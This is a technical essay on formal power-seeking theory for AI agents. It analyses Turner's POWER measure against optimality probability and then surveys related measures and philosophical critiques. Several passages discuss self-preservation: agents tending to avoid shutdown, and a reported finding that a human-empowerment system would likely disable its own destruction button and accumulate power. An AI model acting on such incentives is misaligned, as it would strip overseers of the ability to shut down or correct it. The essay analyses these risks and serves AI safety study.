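An action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads to a state with more POWER, averaged over any randomness in the move. (The paper's definition also counts ties, but here the phrase means strictly more.) The definition compares two actions at one state, so it can't label a whole course of action. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* discusses whether a clown who steals millions from organized crime and then burns the money has gained power. Under this definition, the theft seeks POWER and the burning gives it up.

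### Agreement in the waiting example

At *start*, the agent can take the candy or wait. *Wait* has a POWER of 2/3 and *candy* has 1/2 at every discount factor, so waiting seeks POWER. It is optimal when X, the weighted average of the waiting reward and the better of the two later rewards, is at least as large as the candy reward C. Since C is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below a given value x is x itself. The probability that waiting is optimal is therefore the mean of X:

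P(waiting is optimal) = (1−γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

| Discount factor | POWER after waiting | POWER after taking candy | Waiting is optimal | Candy is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Above γ = 0, the action that leads to more POWER is also the more likely to be optimal. At γ = 0 the whole difference in POWER is already there, but the two actions are equally likely to be optimal. The reason is a difference in timing. An agent choosing an action cares about the reward of the state it is about to enter, which the POWER of that state leaves out. If the action leads to s′, its normalized value is

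(1−γ) × R(s′) + γ × (weighted average of the rewards after s′)

and POWER averages only the second part. When γ is close to 0, that part has almost no weight in the decision. An agent at *start* then simply compares the rewards of *candy* and *wait*, and each is equally likely to be higher. The choice between chocolate and a hug comes one step too late to matter. At γ = 0.01 the probability that waiting is optimal is still only 0.502.

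The same holds in any deterministic environment with continuous IID rewards. At γ = 0, an agent that can move to n different states has a 1/n chance of preferring each one, regardless of its POWER.

The result is different when rewards can tie. Suppose each state's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the rewards at *candy*, *wait*, *chocolate* and *hug* have 16 equally likely combinations. For every γ between 0 and 1, waiting is optimal in 11 of them and candy in 9. Even a very short-sighted agent has some reason to wait, because *candy* and *wait* have the same reward half the time, and then only the later rewards can break the tie.

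Averaging the formula over reward functions gives a general link between POWER and the value of an action. Under IID reward, the first part has the same mean for every action, so

difference in average value between two actions = γ × difference in POWER

An agent might have to make its first move before learning its goal, then learn the goal immediately afterwards and act perfectly from then on. Under IID reward, the move that leads to more POWER is always better for that agent. Optimality probability instead measures how many agents that already know their goals would make the move.

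### The detour example

From s1, the agent can go to s2 or s3. At s2, it can stay indefinitely or move on to s3 at any time, and s3 leads to two terminal states. If the agent's goal is to reach one of the terminal states, going through s2 takes longer than going directly to s3.

Let a be the reward at s2. Let Q be the normalized value of going to s3, which is 1−γ times the reward at s3 plus γ times the better of the two terminal rewards. Q has the same distribution as X in the waiting example, so its mean is 1/2 + γ/6. The agent at s1 has three kinds of plan:

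- go straight to s3, worth Q
- go to s2 and stay there, worth a
- go to s2 and then on to s3, worth (1−γ)a + γQ

The last of these is a weighted average of a and Q, so it is never strictly the best. Going to s2 is therefore optimal exactly when a ≥ Q, which has probability 1 − (1/2 + γ/6) = 1/2 − γ/6.

An agent at s2 can stay for a or leave for Q, so the POWER of s2 is the mean of max(a, Q). This is 2/3 + γ²/12, as in the waiting example. An agent at s3 chooses between two terminal states, so the POWER of s3 is 2/3.

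| Discount factor | POWER of s2 | POWER of s3 | Going to s2 is optimal | Going to s3 is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.667 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 0.9 | 0.734 | 0.667 | 0.350 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

At every discount factor γ above 0, s2 has more POWER, but going there is optimal for fewer goals. Both differences grow as γ rises.

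Turner uses an example with a detour to prove Proposition B.1 in the paper, which states that an action can seek more POWER without being more likely to be optimal. The POWER values in that proof, for uniform rewards at γ = 1, are also 3/4 and 2/3. An early draft by Turner and colleagues likewise gives optimality probabilities of 1/3 for a detour and 2/3 for a direct route.

The detour matters only because a direct route exists. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives an everyday example of this. Someone who wants to reach a random point on Earth quickly should usually start by driving to the nearest airport, but not if they own a private jet that can fly anywhere from where they are.

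It also matters that the agent can stay at s2. If s2 instead led to its own terminal state, the POWER values at γ = 1 would still be 3/4 and 2/3, but each action would be optimal for half of the goals. Some agents that want to end up beyond s3 would now go through s2 to collect its reward once. In the original version they never would, because any reward high enough to make s2 worth visiting would also make it worth staying there.

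### Size of the gain and number of goals

The two measures disagree because POWER is the average of how much an agent can get, while optimality probability is how often an action is best. An agent that goes to s2 when s3 is better loses only Q − ((1−γ)a + γQ) = (1−γ)(Q−a), since it can still go to s3 on the next step. If s2 is best, the agent gains the full difference, a − Q, by going there.

For example, at γ = 0.9, let the reward be 0.5 at s3 and 0.9 at the better terminal state, so Q = 0.86. If s2 has a reward of 0.3, going there first lowers the value by 0.056, a tenth of the difference between 0.86 and 0.3. If s2 has a reward of 0.95, going there raises it by 0.09, the full difference between 0.95 and 0.86. The results averaged over uniform rewards are as follows.

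| Discount factor | Share of goals for which s2 is better | Average gain for those goals | Average loss for the others | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.7% | 0.250 | 0.161 | +0.010 |
| 0.9 | 35.0% | 0.240 | 0.036 | +0.061 |
| 0.99 | 33.5% | 0.249 | 0.004 | +0.081 |

At γ = 0.99, going to s2 is a mistake for two thirds of the goals, but it loses so little value on them that it hardly affects the average. A person who didn't yet know the goal should therefore go to s2 first. The overall average is γ³/12, which is γ times the difference in POWER, in agreement with the general formula.

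We can make the disagreement as large as we like. Suppose s3 leads to 99 terminal states instead of two, and s2 is unchanged. At γ = 1, s2 then has a POWER of 100/101 and s3 has 99/100, so going to s2 still seeks POWER. But going to s2 is optimal only if s2 has the highest reward of 100 states, which happens for 1% of goals.

More generally, suppose s2 offers m permanent outcomes that s3 does not, including staying at s2, while s3 leads to n others. At γ = 1, s2 always has more POWER, because the agent there can still do everything it could do from s3. But the probability that going to s2 is optimal is m/(m+n), which is above one half only if m is greater than n. Only the outcomes unique to s2 count in favor of going there, because the agent would reach any of the others by going directly to s3.

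The problem remains when we compare states over all permutations of the rewards. At γ = 1, s2 has at least as much POWER as s3 under every reward distribution. Yet if we assign five different rewards to the five states, going to s2 is optimal in only 40 of the 120 arrangements. Turner's Proposition B.4 states that an action can tend to seek POWER without tending to be optimal.

In an early draft, Turner and colleagues suggested making the two measures agree by removing every move that, from the agent's starting point, no goal makes strictly worthwhile. For an agent starting at s1, the move from s2 to s3 is such a move. Without it, the POWER of s2 at γ = 1 falls to 1/2, below the 2/3 of s3, which matches the ranking by optimality probability. But POWER then depends on where the agent started. An agent that starts at s2 can go to s3, so the corrected figure of 1/2 would understate its ability.

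The measures can also disagree without a detour. Suppose an agent at a crossroads can stay there or move to any of six terminal states. At every discount factor, the crossroads has a POWER of 7/8 and each terminal state has 1/2, so staying seeks far more POWER than any other action. But a policy assigns one action to each state, so an agent whose policy is to stay will stay forever. That is optimal only if the crossroads has the highest of the seven rewards. The probability of this is 1/7, and each of the six moves is equally likely to be optimal. For six goals out of seven, then, an optimal agent gives up its options immediately by moving to a terminal state. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* compares such agents to consumers, who earn money in order to spend it.

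### What it means to be optimal at a discount factor of one

The figures of 1/3 and 2/3 for the detour depend on what "optimal" means at γ = 1. Turner and colleagues define optimality probability using the policies that remain optimal as γ approaches 1. They also define average-optimal policies, which need only achieve the best long-run average reward from every state.

This doesn't affect POWER, because one wasted step doesn't change the value in the limit, but it does affect which policies count as optimal. Suppose one of the terminal states beyond s3 has the highest reward. An agent that goes there through s2 arrives one step later than an agent that goes directly, but both have the same long-run average reward, so both routes are optimal by that criterion. At any γ below 1, the delay lowers the value by (1−γ)(Q−a). This loss shrinks towards zero but stays positive, so the detour is never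 among the policies that remain optimal as γ approaches 1.

| Meaning of "optimal" at γ = 1 | Going to s2 is optimal | Going to s3 is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Still optimal as γ approaches 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Best long-run average reward | 1 | 2/3 |

If only the average counts, going to s2 is always among the optimal choices, because an agent there can stay or go on to s3, whichever is better. The action with more POWER is then also more likely to be optimal, so the counterexample no longer holds.

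The first meaning is the better guide to what a patient agent would do, because a wasted step lowers the agent's return at least slightly whenever the discount factor is below 1. The differential value, which measures how far the total reward is above or below the long-run average, distinguishes the two routes without discounting. With a reward of 0.3 at s2 and 0.9 at the best terminal state, the detour loses 0.6 of reward once, so the direct route's differential value is 0.6 higher.

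This also matters when estimating optimality probability by computer. A program that finds the best average reward at γ = 1 can calculate POWER correctly, but it will report a tie between the detour and the direct route for two thirds of the goals. If it breaks ties by taking the first action in its list, its results will depend on the order of the list. Using a discount factor slightly below 1 avoids this if the program's numerical error is smaller than the value lost by wasting one step.

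### Skewed rewards

The two measures can disagree even without a detour if the rewards are unevenly distributed. In an example from the sixth draft of the paper, the agent can enter a terminal state immediately or pass through two further states and then choose between two other terminal states. Rewards are IID between 0 and 1, and the probability that a reward is below x is x², so high rewards are more common than low ones. Turner and colleagues report that at γ = 0.12, entering the first terminal state immediately is more likely to be optimal, although it leads to less POWER.

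*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives the probability as about 91%, which is a mistake. Write Y for the normalized value of the longer route:

Y = (1−γ) × (reward at the first state) + γ(1−γ) × (reward at the second) + γ² × (better terminal reward)

The probability that a reward drawn from this distribution is at least Y is 1 − E[Y²]. At γ = 0.12, Y has a mean of 0.669 and a variance of 0.044, so E[Y²] is 0.491 and the probability is 50.9%. No other discount factor would give 91% either, because the mean of Y is never below 2/3. E[Y²] is therefore at least 4/9, and the probability is at most 5/9, or about 56%.

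The counterexample still works, but by a narrow margin. The terminal state has less POWER than the first state on the longer route (0.667 versus 0.683), yet entering it is optimal for slightly more than half of the goals. Entering it remains optimal for more than half up to γ ≈ 0.43, but never for more than about 51.1%. At higher discount factors the choice at the end of the longer route matters more, and at γ = 1 the terminal state is optimal for only a third of the goals.

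The effect comes from averaging. Y combines several rewards, which pulls it towards the mean. With this distribution the mean is below the median, so a single reward is above the mean more than half the time. The post gives the same explanation.

A more lopsided distribution produces a much larger majority. Suppose each state has a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and otherwise 0, and the longer route has 100 states on the way to the final choice. The terminal state has a reward of 1 for 95% of goals, and for those goals the agent can do no better than enter it. The longer route is optimal for fewer than 6% of goals, because 100 states almost always include at least one with no reward. But at γ = 0.99 the longer route leads to more POWER, 0.968 compared with 0.950, because it is only slightly worse for most goals and much better for the 5% that give the terminal state no reward.

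### When the two measures agree

Proposition 6.9 of Turner and colleagues gives conditions under which an action tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal, at every discount factor from 0 to 1. In one of the paper's examples, the agent chooses between two regions. The left region contains a pair of states like *home* and its neighbour. The right region is the same except that the agent can stay at either state, so it offers a copy of everything on the left plus one more option.

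The proof pairs reward functions using the same kind of swap as Proposition 6.6. If going left is optimal for some reward function, swapping the rewards of matching states in the two regions makes going right optimal.

The swap must not change the value of any other action, or that action might become the best one. So the proposition requires that the agent can reach the two regions only through the two actions being compared. The part about POWER instead requires that the agent can't return to the state where it made the choice if it takes the action with fewer options.

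The detour example doesn't meet these conditions in either direction of the comparison. Going to s2 offers more outcomes, but two of them come a step later than by the direct route, so they aren't copies. The waiting example doesn't meet them at discount factors below 1 either, because the agent gets candy one step sooner than it could get chocolate or a hug. The agreement we found there depends on the uniform rewards.

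The link between POWER and optimality can fail, for example when the five states of the waiting example are assigned the rewards 1, 0.98, 0.9, 0 and 0. There are 60 different arrangements, and *wait* has more POWER than *candy* in 40 of them, at every discount factor. At γ = 0.5, though, taking the candy is optimal in 32 arrangements and waiting in only 28. With two good terminal rewards in reach, a poor reward at *wait* often makes the delay not worth it.

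Timing no longer causes this problem when γ is close enough to 1 and the agent faces a fork, meaning that each action leads to its own set of permanent outcomes and the sets don't overlap. Proposition 6.12 then ranks the actions by POWER, as it did for *wait* and *candy*. Theorem 6.13 does the same for optimality probability, using average-optimal policies. The theorem is directly about where these policies end up, not which action the agent takes next, but at a fork each outcome can be reached through only one action, so the outcome determines the action. In the detour example, the outcomes beyond s3 can be reached both ways, so they don't determine which way the agent went.

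*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* applies this to a Tic-Tac-Toe position with six possible moves. One move keeps the game going and leads to a choice among five final boards, while each of the other five ends the game. If every board has an independent reward and the agent cares enough about the future, each of the ten final boards is equally likely to be the best. The move that continues the game is therefore optimal for 50% of goals, and each of the other moves is optimal for 10%.

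In forks like this, the action with more POWER is also more likely to be optimal, but a small difference in POWER can accompany a large difference in that probability. Suppose one action leads to 1,000 terminal states and the only other action leads to 100. With uniform rewards at γ = 1, their POWER differs by less than 0.01, but the first action is ten times as likely to be optimal.

Also, the action most likely to be optimal can still be optimal for fewer than half of the goals. For example, if one action leads to two terminal states and three others lead to one each, the first is optimal for two fifths of the goals.

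Even at a fork, the outcomes on one side have to match outcomes on the other for more POWER to imply a higher chance of being optimal. In the earlier comparison at γ = 1, a choice between two terminal states had a POWER of 0.667 and a choice among three separate two-state cycles had 0.675. Yet if an agent has to pick one of these two sets, the terminal states are optimal for about 52% of goals. A cycle's value is the average of two rewards, so it varies less than a single reward. The best of the three cycles is therefore rarely very bad, but it is also less likely to be the best outcome available.

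Turner and colleagues care most about shutdown, where the outcomes usually overlap. An agent that avoids shutdown now can usually still shut down later, just as Pac-Man can avoid a ghost and run into it afterwards. Avoiding shutdown is therefore a detour for any agent whose goal is best met by being off. But if shutdown is a single terminal state, n is 1 in the earlier formula, while m, the number of outcomes open only to an agent that keeps running, may be in the thousands. Under IID reward, a sufficiently patient agent then avoids shutdown for nearly all goals. The detour reverses this result only when the direct route leads to more outcomes than the detour adds.

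The graph of an environment doesn't always determine whether the action with more POWER is more likely to be optimal, because the answer can depend on the reward distribution. In the sixth draft, Turner and colleagues wrote that they expected actions with more POWER to often be more likely to be optimal, but they left open how often this would hold in environments drawn at random.

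## Deciding what a power value is evidence for

Counting the states an agent can reach is a simpler way to measure its options. A count requires neither a reward distribution nor a discount factor, and it keeps growing as the agent gains options, while POWER levels off near 1. But the count doesn't reflect how soon the agent can reach a state, how likely it is to get there, or whether it can stay.

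### Reachable states and empowerment

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, takes account of timing and chance. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the state n steps later, or the most bits of information that the actions can carry about that state. In a deterministic environment, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after n steps. Chance reduces empowerment. If the agent on ice slips into the wrong state with probability 0.1, its empowerment over the next step is 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if it never slips.

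The table applies the measures to the earlier states A (ten terminal states in one step), B (a hall, then 100 terminal states) and C (100 rooms that all lead to one terminal state).

| State | States within reach | Empowerment, n = 1 | Empowerment, n = 2 | POWER at zero | POWER at one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| B | 101 | 0 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.500 | 0.990 |
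| C | 101 | 6.64 bits | 0 bits | 0.990 | 0.500 |

B and C have the same count, although only B offers a lasting choice. When n is 1, empowerment ranks the states as POWER does at a discount factor of zero, and when n is 2, it ranks them as POWER does at a discount factor of one.

Turner and colleagues object in an appendix that the choice of n is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount factor. Letting n grow doesn't always help, because empowerment may not converge. Suppose an agent at a hub can enter either of two rooms but must then come straight back. Its empowerment at the hub is 1 bit when n is odd, because it could end up in either room, and 0 when n is even, because it must end up back at the hub. The hub's POWER, by contrast, approaches 0.583 as γ approaches 1.

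The appendix also compares two environments in which empowerment is the same for every horizon n, although one clearly gives the agent more control. In a small version of the first, the agent chooses between two middle states, each of which leads to its own terminal state. In the second, the agent can go from either middle state to either terminal state. Empowerment is 1 bit in both. But if the left middle state and the right terminal state each have a reward of 1, the agent can collect both rewards only in the second environment. With uniform rewards, POWER at γ = 0.5 is 0.617 in the first environment and 0.667 in the second.

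A defender of empowerment could answer that POWER needs a chosen horizon too. When we have no particular agent in mind, we must pick γ just as we must pick n. We could also average empowerment over all horizons with discount weights, which gives the hub 1/(1+γ) bits, approaching half a bit as γ approaches 1. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mention a discounted version that Myers and colleagues used in 2024. But averaging can't distinguish the two environments with middle states, because their empowerment is equal at every horizon.

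Turner and colleagues concede that a different adjustment might work, which is to measure the information that the agent's choice of policy carries about its whole path. The second environment then gets 2 bits, because it has four possible paths, and the first gets 1. The hub gets 1 bit at any horizon, as long as the policy always picks the same room. If the agent could choose again on each visit, the number of paths would double every two steps and the measure would again grow without limit.

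This adjustment removes the difference between B and C. Each offers 100 paths, so both now get 6.64 bits, even though all the paths from C end in the same place. At γ = 0.99, POWER is 0.985 for B and 0.505 for C. To restore the difference, a defender would have to give more weight to paths that differ for longer, and perhaps to differences that matter more, which POWER already does through reward functions and discounting.

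Empowerment still has two practical advantages over POWER. It distinguishes large numbers of options more clearly. Empowerment is 6.6 bits for 100 terminal states and 10.0 bits for 1,000, while POWER under uniform rewards is 0.990 and 0.999. Empowerment has also been used in games, where, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, software that minimizes a human player's empowerment acts as an adversary and software that maximizes it is helpful. They prefer POWER for MDPs because it is based on optimal value.

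### Agents that can't find the best policy

The lottery-ticket objection mentioned earlier arises from this reliance on optimal value. Whether it applies depends on when the winner is determined. Suppose a shop sells a million scratch cards, and one of them has already won. In a model of this particular shop, one available policy is to buy the winning card, so the optimal value includes the full prize, even though a real customer has a one-in-a-million chance of picking it. If the draw takes place after the sale, no card is better than any other when the customer chooses, so the optimal value reflects only a one-in-a-million chance of the prize. POWER therefore overstates what an agent can do when the facts are settled but the agent doesn't know them.

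For bounded agents, meaning agents with limited knowledge or computing ability, Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy with a function, pol, which takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns the best policy the agent knows about:

bounded POWER of s = average over R of { E[ (1−γ) × value of the next state under pol(R, γ) ] }

For γ = 1, we take the limit of the normalized value, as before. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

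Their example is the earlier environment with two terminal states on the left and three on the right, two of which are almost impossible to find. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, bounded POWER at the start rises as the agent learns:

| What the agent knows | What it obtains | Bounded POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | The reward of a random outcome | 1/2 |
| How to reach three outcomes | The best of three rewards | 3/4 |
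| How to reach all five | The best of five rewards | 5/6 |

The environment and the agent's position don't change, so all of the gain comes from learning. Ordinary POWER is 5/6 from the beginning. Mistaken beliefs can also lower the bounded measure below the score for acting at random. An agent that always mistook the worst of the five outcomes for the best would score 1/6.

This realism requires someone to specify pol. For a trained system, that means running the training method on many reward functions or having a good model of what the method would produce. The theorems about visit distributions also no longer apply directly, because the agent may not know about the extra options.

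Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, look for results that don't require optimal policies or full observation. Their results rely on retargetability, which roughly means that changing a decision procedure's goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose a procedure chooses among candy, chocolate and a hug by looking only at their rewards, perhaps with frequent mistakes. Over all rearrangements of the rewards, it must choose each outcome equally often, so it chooses chocolate or a hug two thirds of the time. A procedure that takes candy regardless of the rewards can't be redirected, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

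### Measures of human power

Heitzig and Potham allow for limited ability from the start. They want to measure the power of people, so that an AI system can be given the aim of preserving and increasing it, whereas Turner set out to predict what AI systems would do. In their 2026 paper a goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach. The person's capability for that goal is the discounted probability of reaching it, given a model of how the person, other people and the AI system would behave. Individual power is then

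individual power in bits = log₂ of the sum, over all goals, of capability^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2. If a person can attain any one of k goals with certainty and without delay, the formula gives log₂ k, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes is worth 0 bits, because each of the four goals has a capability of 1/2 and contributes 1/4, which makes the sum 1 and its logarithm 0. The difference is much smaller for POWER under uniform rewards, which is 0.667 for the certain outcomes and 0.617 for the coin tosses.

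The measure treats time differently from POWER in two ways. It counts a goal as attained when the person first reaches it, and gives no further credit for being able to stay. It also gives more weight to the number of options relative to delay. If every terminal state is a separate goal and the person never makes mistakes, B gets more power than A once their discount factor exceeds 0.316. Under POWER, B overtakes A at about 0.835, because going from ten options to 100 raises the expected best reward by only 0.08.

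A second discount factor, the AI system's own, determines how much people's future power counts in its decisions. The formula for long-term power gives extra weight to moments when people have little power and to people who have less than others. For example, if two people each start with 1 bit of power and the inequality parameter is 1, no increase in one person's power can make up for taking away the other's only bit.

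Human error can make extra options harmful. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. The parameter β measures how reliably they choose. The best number of options is approximately (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19, which gives the person 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, the person makes so many mistakes that they have only 1.5 bits. An AI system that maximized empowerment would instead offer as many options as possible.

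The same reasoning supports having the system ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the system obeys at once, the person's capability for the intended goal is 0.891. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.964, because most mistakes then lead to another attempt. Asking for a second lowers it slightly, to 0.958, because it adds delay and makes an accidental refusal more likely.

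In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version of their power measure on a small grid where a locked door blocked a simulated human from a goal. The robot didn't know the goal, and both discount factors were 0.99. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The experiment shows that a robot can learn to help from such a measure in a very simple world, but there was only one human and no conflict of interest.

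Heitzig and Potham also find that the system would probably disable a button that destroys it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help, and that it might gain more power for itself than for the people it serves. A high score is only as reliable as the model of human behaviour used to calculate it. They warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world, which would make people look more capable than they are.

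### Reward in training

Bounded POWER still treats the reward function as the agent's goal, which Turner now thinks was a serious mistake. In his 2023 notice on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he calls the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" and directs readers to his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

In that essay, Turner argues that reward is a signal a training algorithm uses to adjust a system. When reward follows an action, the algorithm strengthens the computations that produced the action. The trained system does not necessarily pursue reward, or whatever the designer was rewarding.

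The environment with five outcomes shows one way a trained agent's behavior can differ from the optimal policy. Suppose one of the almost unreachable outcomes has a reward of 1, the common outcome on the right has 0.6, and the others have none. The optimal policy goes to the outcome worth 1. An agent trained by trial and error will almost certainly never get there, so that reward never affects its training, and it learns to go to the common outcome instead. We don't know whether it has learned to value that outcome or just to repeat certain actions, and the difference could matter in a new environment.

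Turner once defended studying optimal policies against a critic who called it misguided. He pointed out that some training algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, and argued that anyone whose proposal would be unsafe at the optimum should explain why real training would be safe. He has since said that the critic was right, but he still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan using their own goals. For such systems, the average in POWER should be taken over the goals that training might produce, which may be quite different from the reward functions that designers might write.

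The notice says that the later work with Tadepalli treats reward functions more realistically. One alignment researcher has defended the original work as a way to explain instrumental convergence to machine learning researchers and as a possible basis for designing systems without power-seeking incentives. Those may be good uses, but they don't answer the objection about reward.

### Philosophical assessments

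*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) avoids the question of reward by starting from an agent's final goals. The agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes, and it maximizes the expected utility of the outcome. Each strategy gives a probability distribution over outcomes, called a lottery. In Tarsney's simplest definition, one position offers more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more.

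Tarsney then imagines an agent with a random utility function. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike and may rule out only one pattern of preferences, complete indifference. The agent is more likely to choose the position with more power, because it loses nothing by doing so and gains for some goals. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

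This framework has no discount factor. Utility depends only on the final outcome, so a delay doesn't lower utility unless the outcomes record it. This changes the result in the detour example. If the only outcomes are the three places where the agent could end up, a random agent takes the detour two thirds of the time. It always takes the detour when staying at s2 is best, and takes it half the time otherwise, because both routes are then equally good for its goal. Under Turner's definition, the detour is optimal for only a third of goals.

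The weakness of Tarsney's definitions is that they leave many positions unranked. He proves that no complete ranking could correctly predict, for every distribution he allows, which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. In his proof, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. For ten outcomes, the best expected utilities are as follows.

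| The agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.111 | 0.250 |
| Independent and uniform (average) | 0.545 | 0.568 |

POWER always ranks the two positions once we fix a distribution, but the ranking depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Tarsney's proof shows that a better formula couldn't remove this dependence, because someone who knows only that an agent's goals satisfy Tarsney's assumptions can't always say which position the agent will prefer.

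He expects the argument to be more useful when applied to agents that could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no position could serve it better. In a world where even the most powerful agents face strong rivals and large risks, power-seeking would be harder to predict.

Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, worries instead that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, the claim that power is useful is true by definition and therefore uninformative. This objection applies only partly to POWER. Because POWER averages over many goals, a position with more of it can be worse for a particular agent, and even for most agents, as in the detour example. But by construction, a position with more POWER lets agents achieve more from the next step on, averaged over the chosen distribution.

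Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even randomly selected desires would bias an agent towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but doubts that this would lead an agent to disempower people, since having fewer people to interact with could close off options.

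Thorstad's own criticism starts from the difference between what would help an agent and what it will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To show that AI is an existential threat, one would have to show that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. POWER is too general a notion to show this, because an agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals whether it wants to benefit humanity or drink green tea.

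One agent can also gain power without another losing it. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza, each of whom would go along with anyone else's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. A model with a single decision-maker can represent such conflict only as part of the environment.

Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. The states might differ only in whether the agent counts one sheep or two. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. With 100 states and independent uniform rewards, Dreamland's POWER at γ = 1 is 0.990. Either designers could solve the shutdown problem by building Dreamland, or a sophisticated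 agent would see that its states are all much the same. In the second case, each reward function should give every Dreamland state the same reward, which lowers Dreamland's POWER to 0.5, the same as for shutdown.

The second answer is more plausible, but it means that counting states alone can't show that an agent would avoid shutdown. We also need a reason to think the agent cares about the differences between the outcomes it could reach by staying on. We have one for an agent that wants paperclips, since some of those outcomes contain many more paperclips than others.

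Thorstad's last objection resembles the earlier one about counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Thorstad argues that if an agent values shutdown above everything else, other arrangements of its values matter only if it could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her, and doesn't think it was just luck that these values weren't reversed. Training might likewise make some arrangements far more probable than others. Neither the theorems nor Thorstad's example can establish how probable each arrangement is, because that depends on the training. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

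### Three claims about an action

People may cite POWER as evidence that an action leads to a state with more achievable value on average, that the action is often optimal, or that a trained system will take it. In the environment with five outcomes, the answer is different for each claim. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the state on the right has more POWER than the state on the left. Going right is optimal for 60% of goals, because three of the five outcomes are there. But an agent that has learned by trial and error knows only one outcome on the right and two on the left, so it goes right for only a third of goals, even if it pursues its goal as well as it can.

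The POWER values directly support only the first claim, and only for the chosen reward distribution, discount factor and model of the environment. They exclude the reward on arrival. Supporting the second claim requires calculating the optimality probability or showing that the environment meets a theorem's conditions, for example by containing a fork with matching outcomes. The third claim requires evidence about the system's learned goals and its skills. If we trained many agents in this environment and most went left, that would be no reason to doubt that the state on the right has more POWER.
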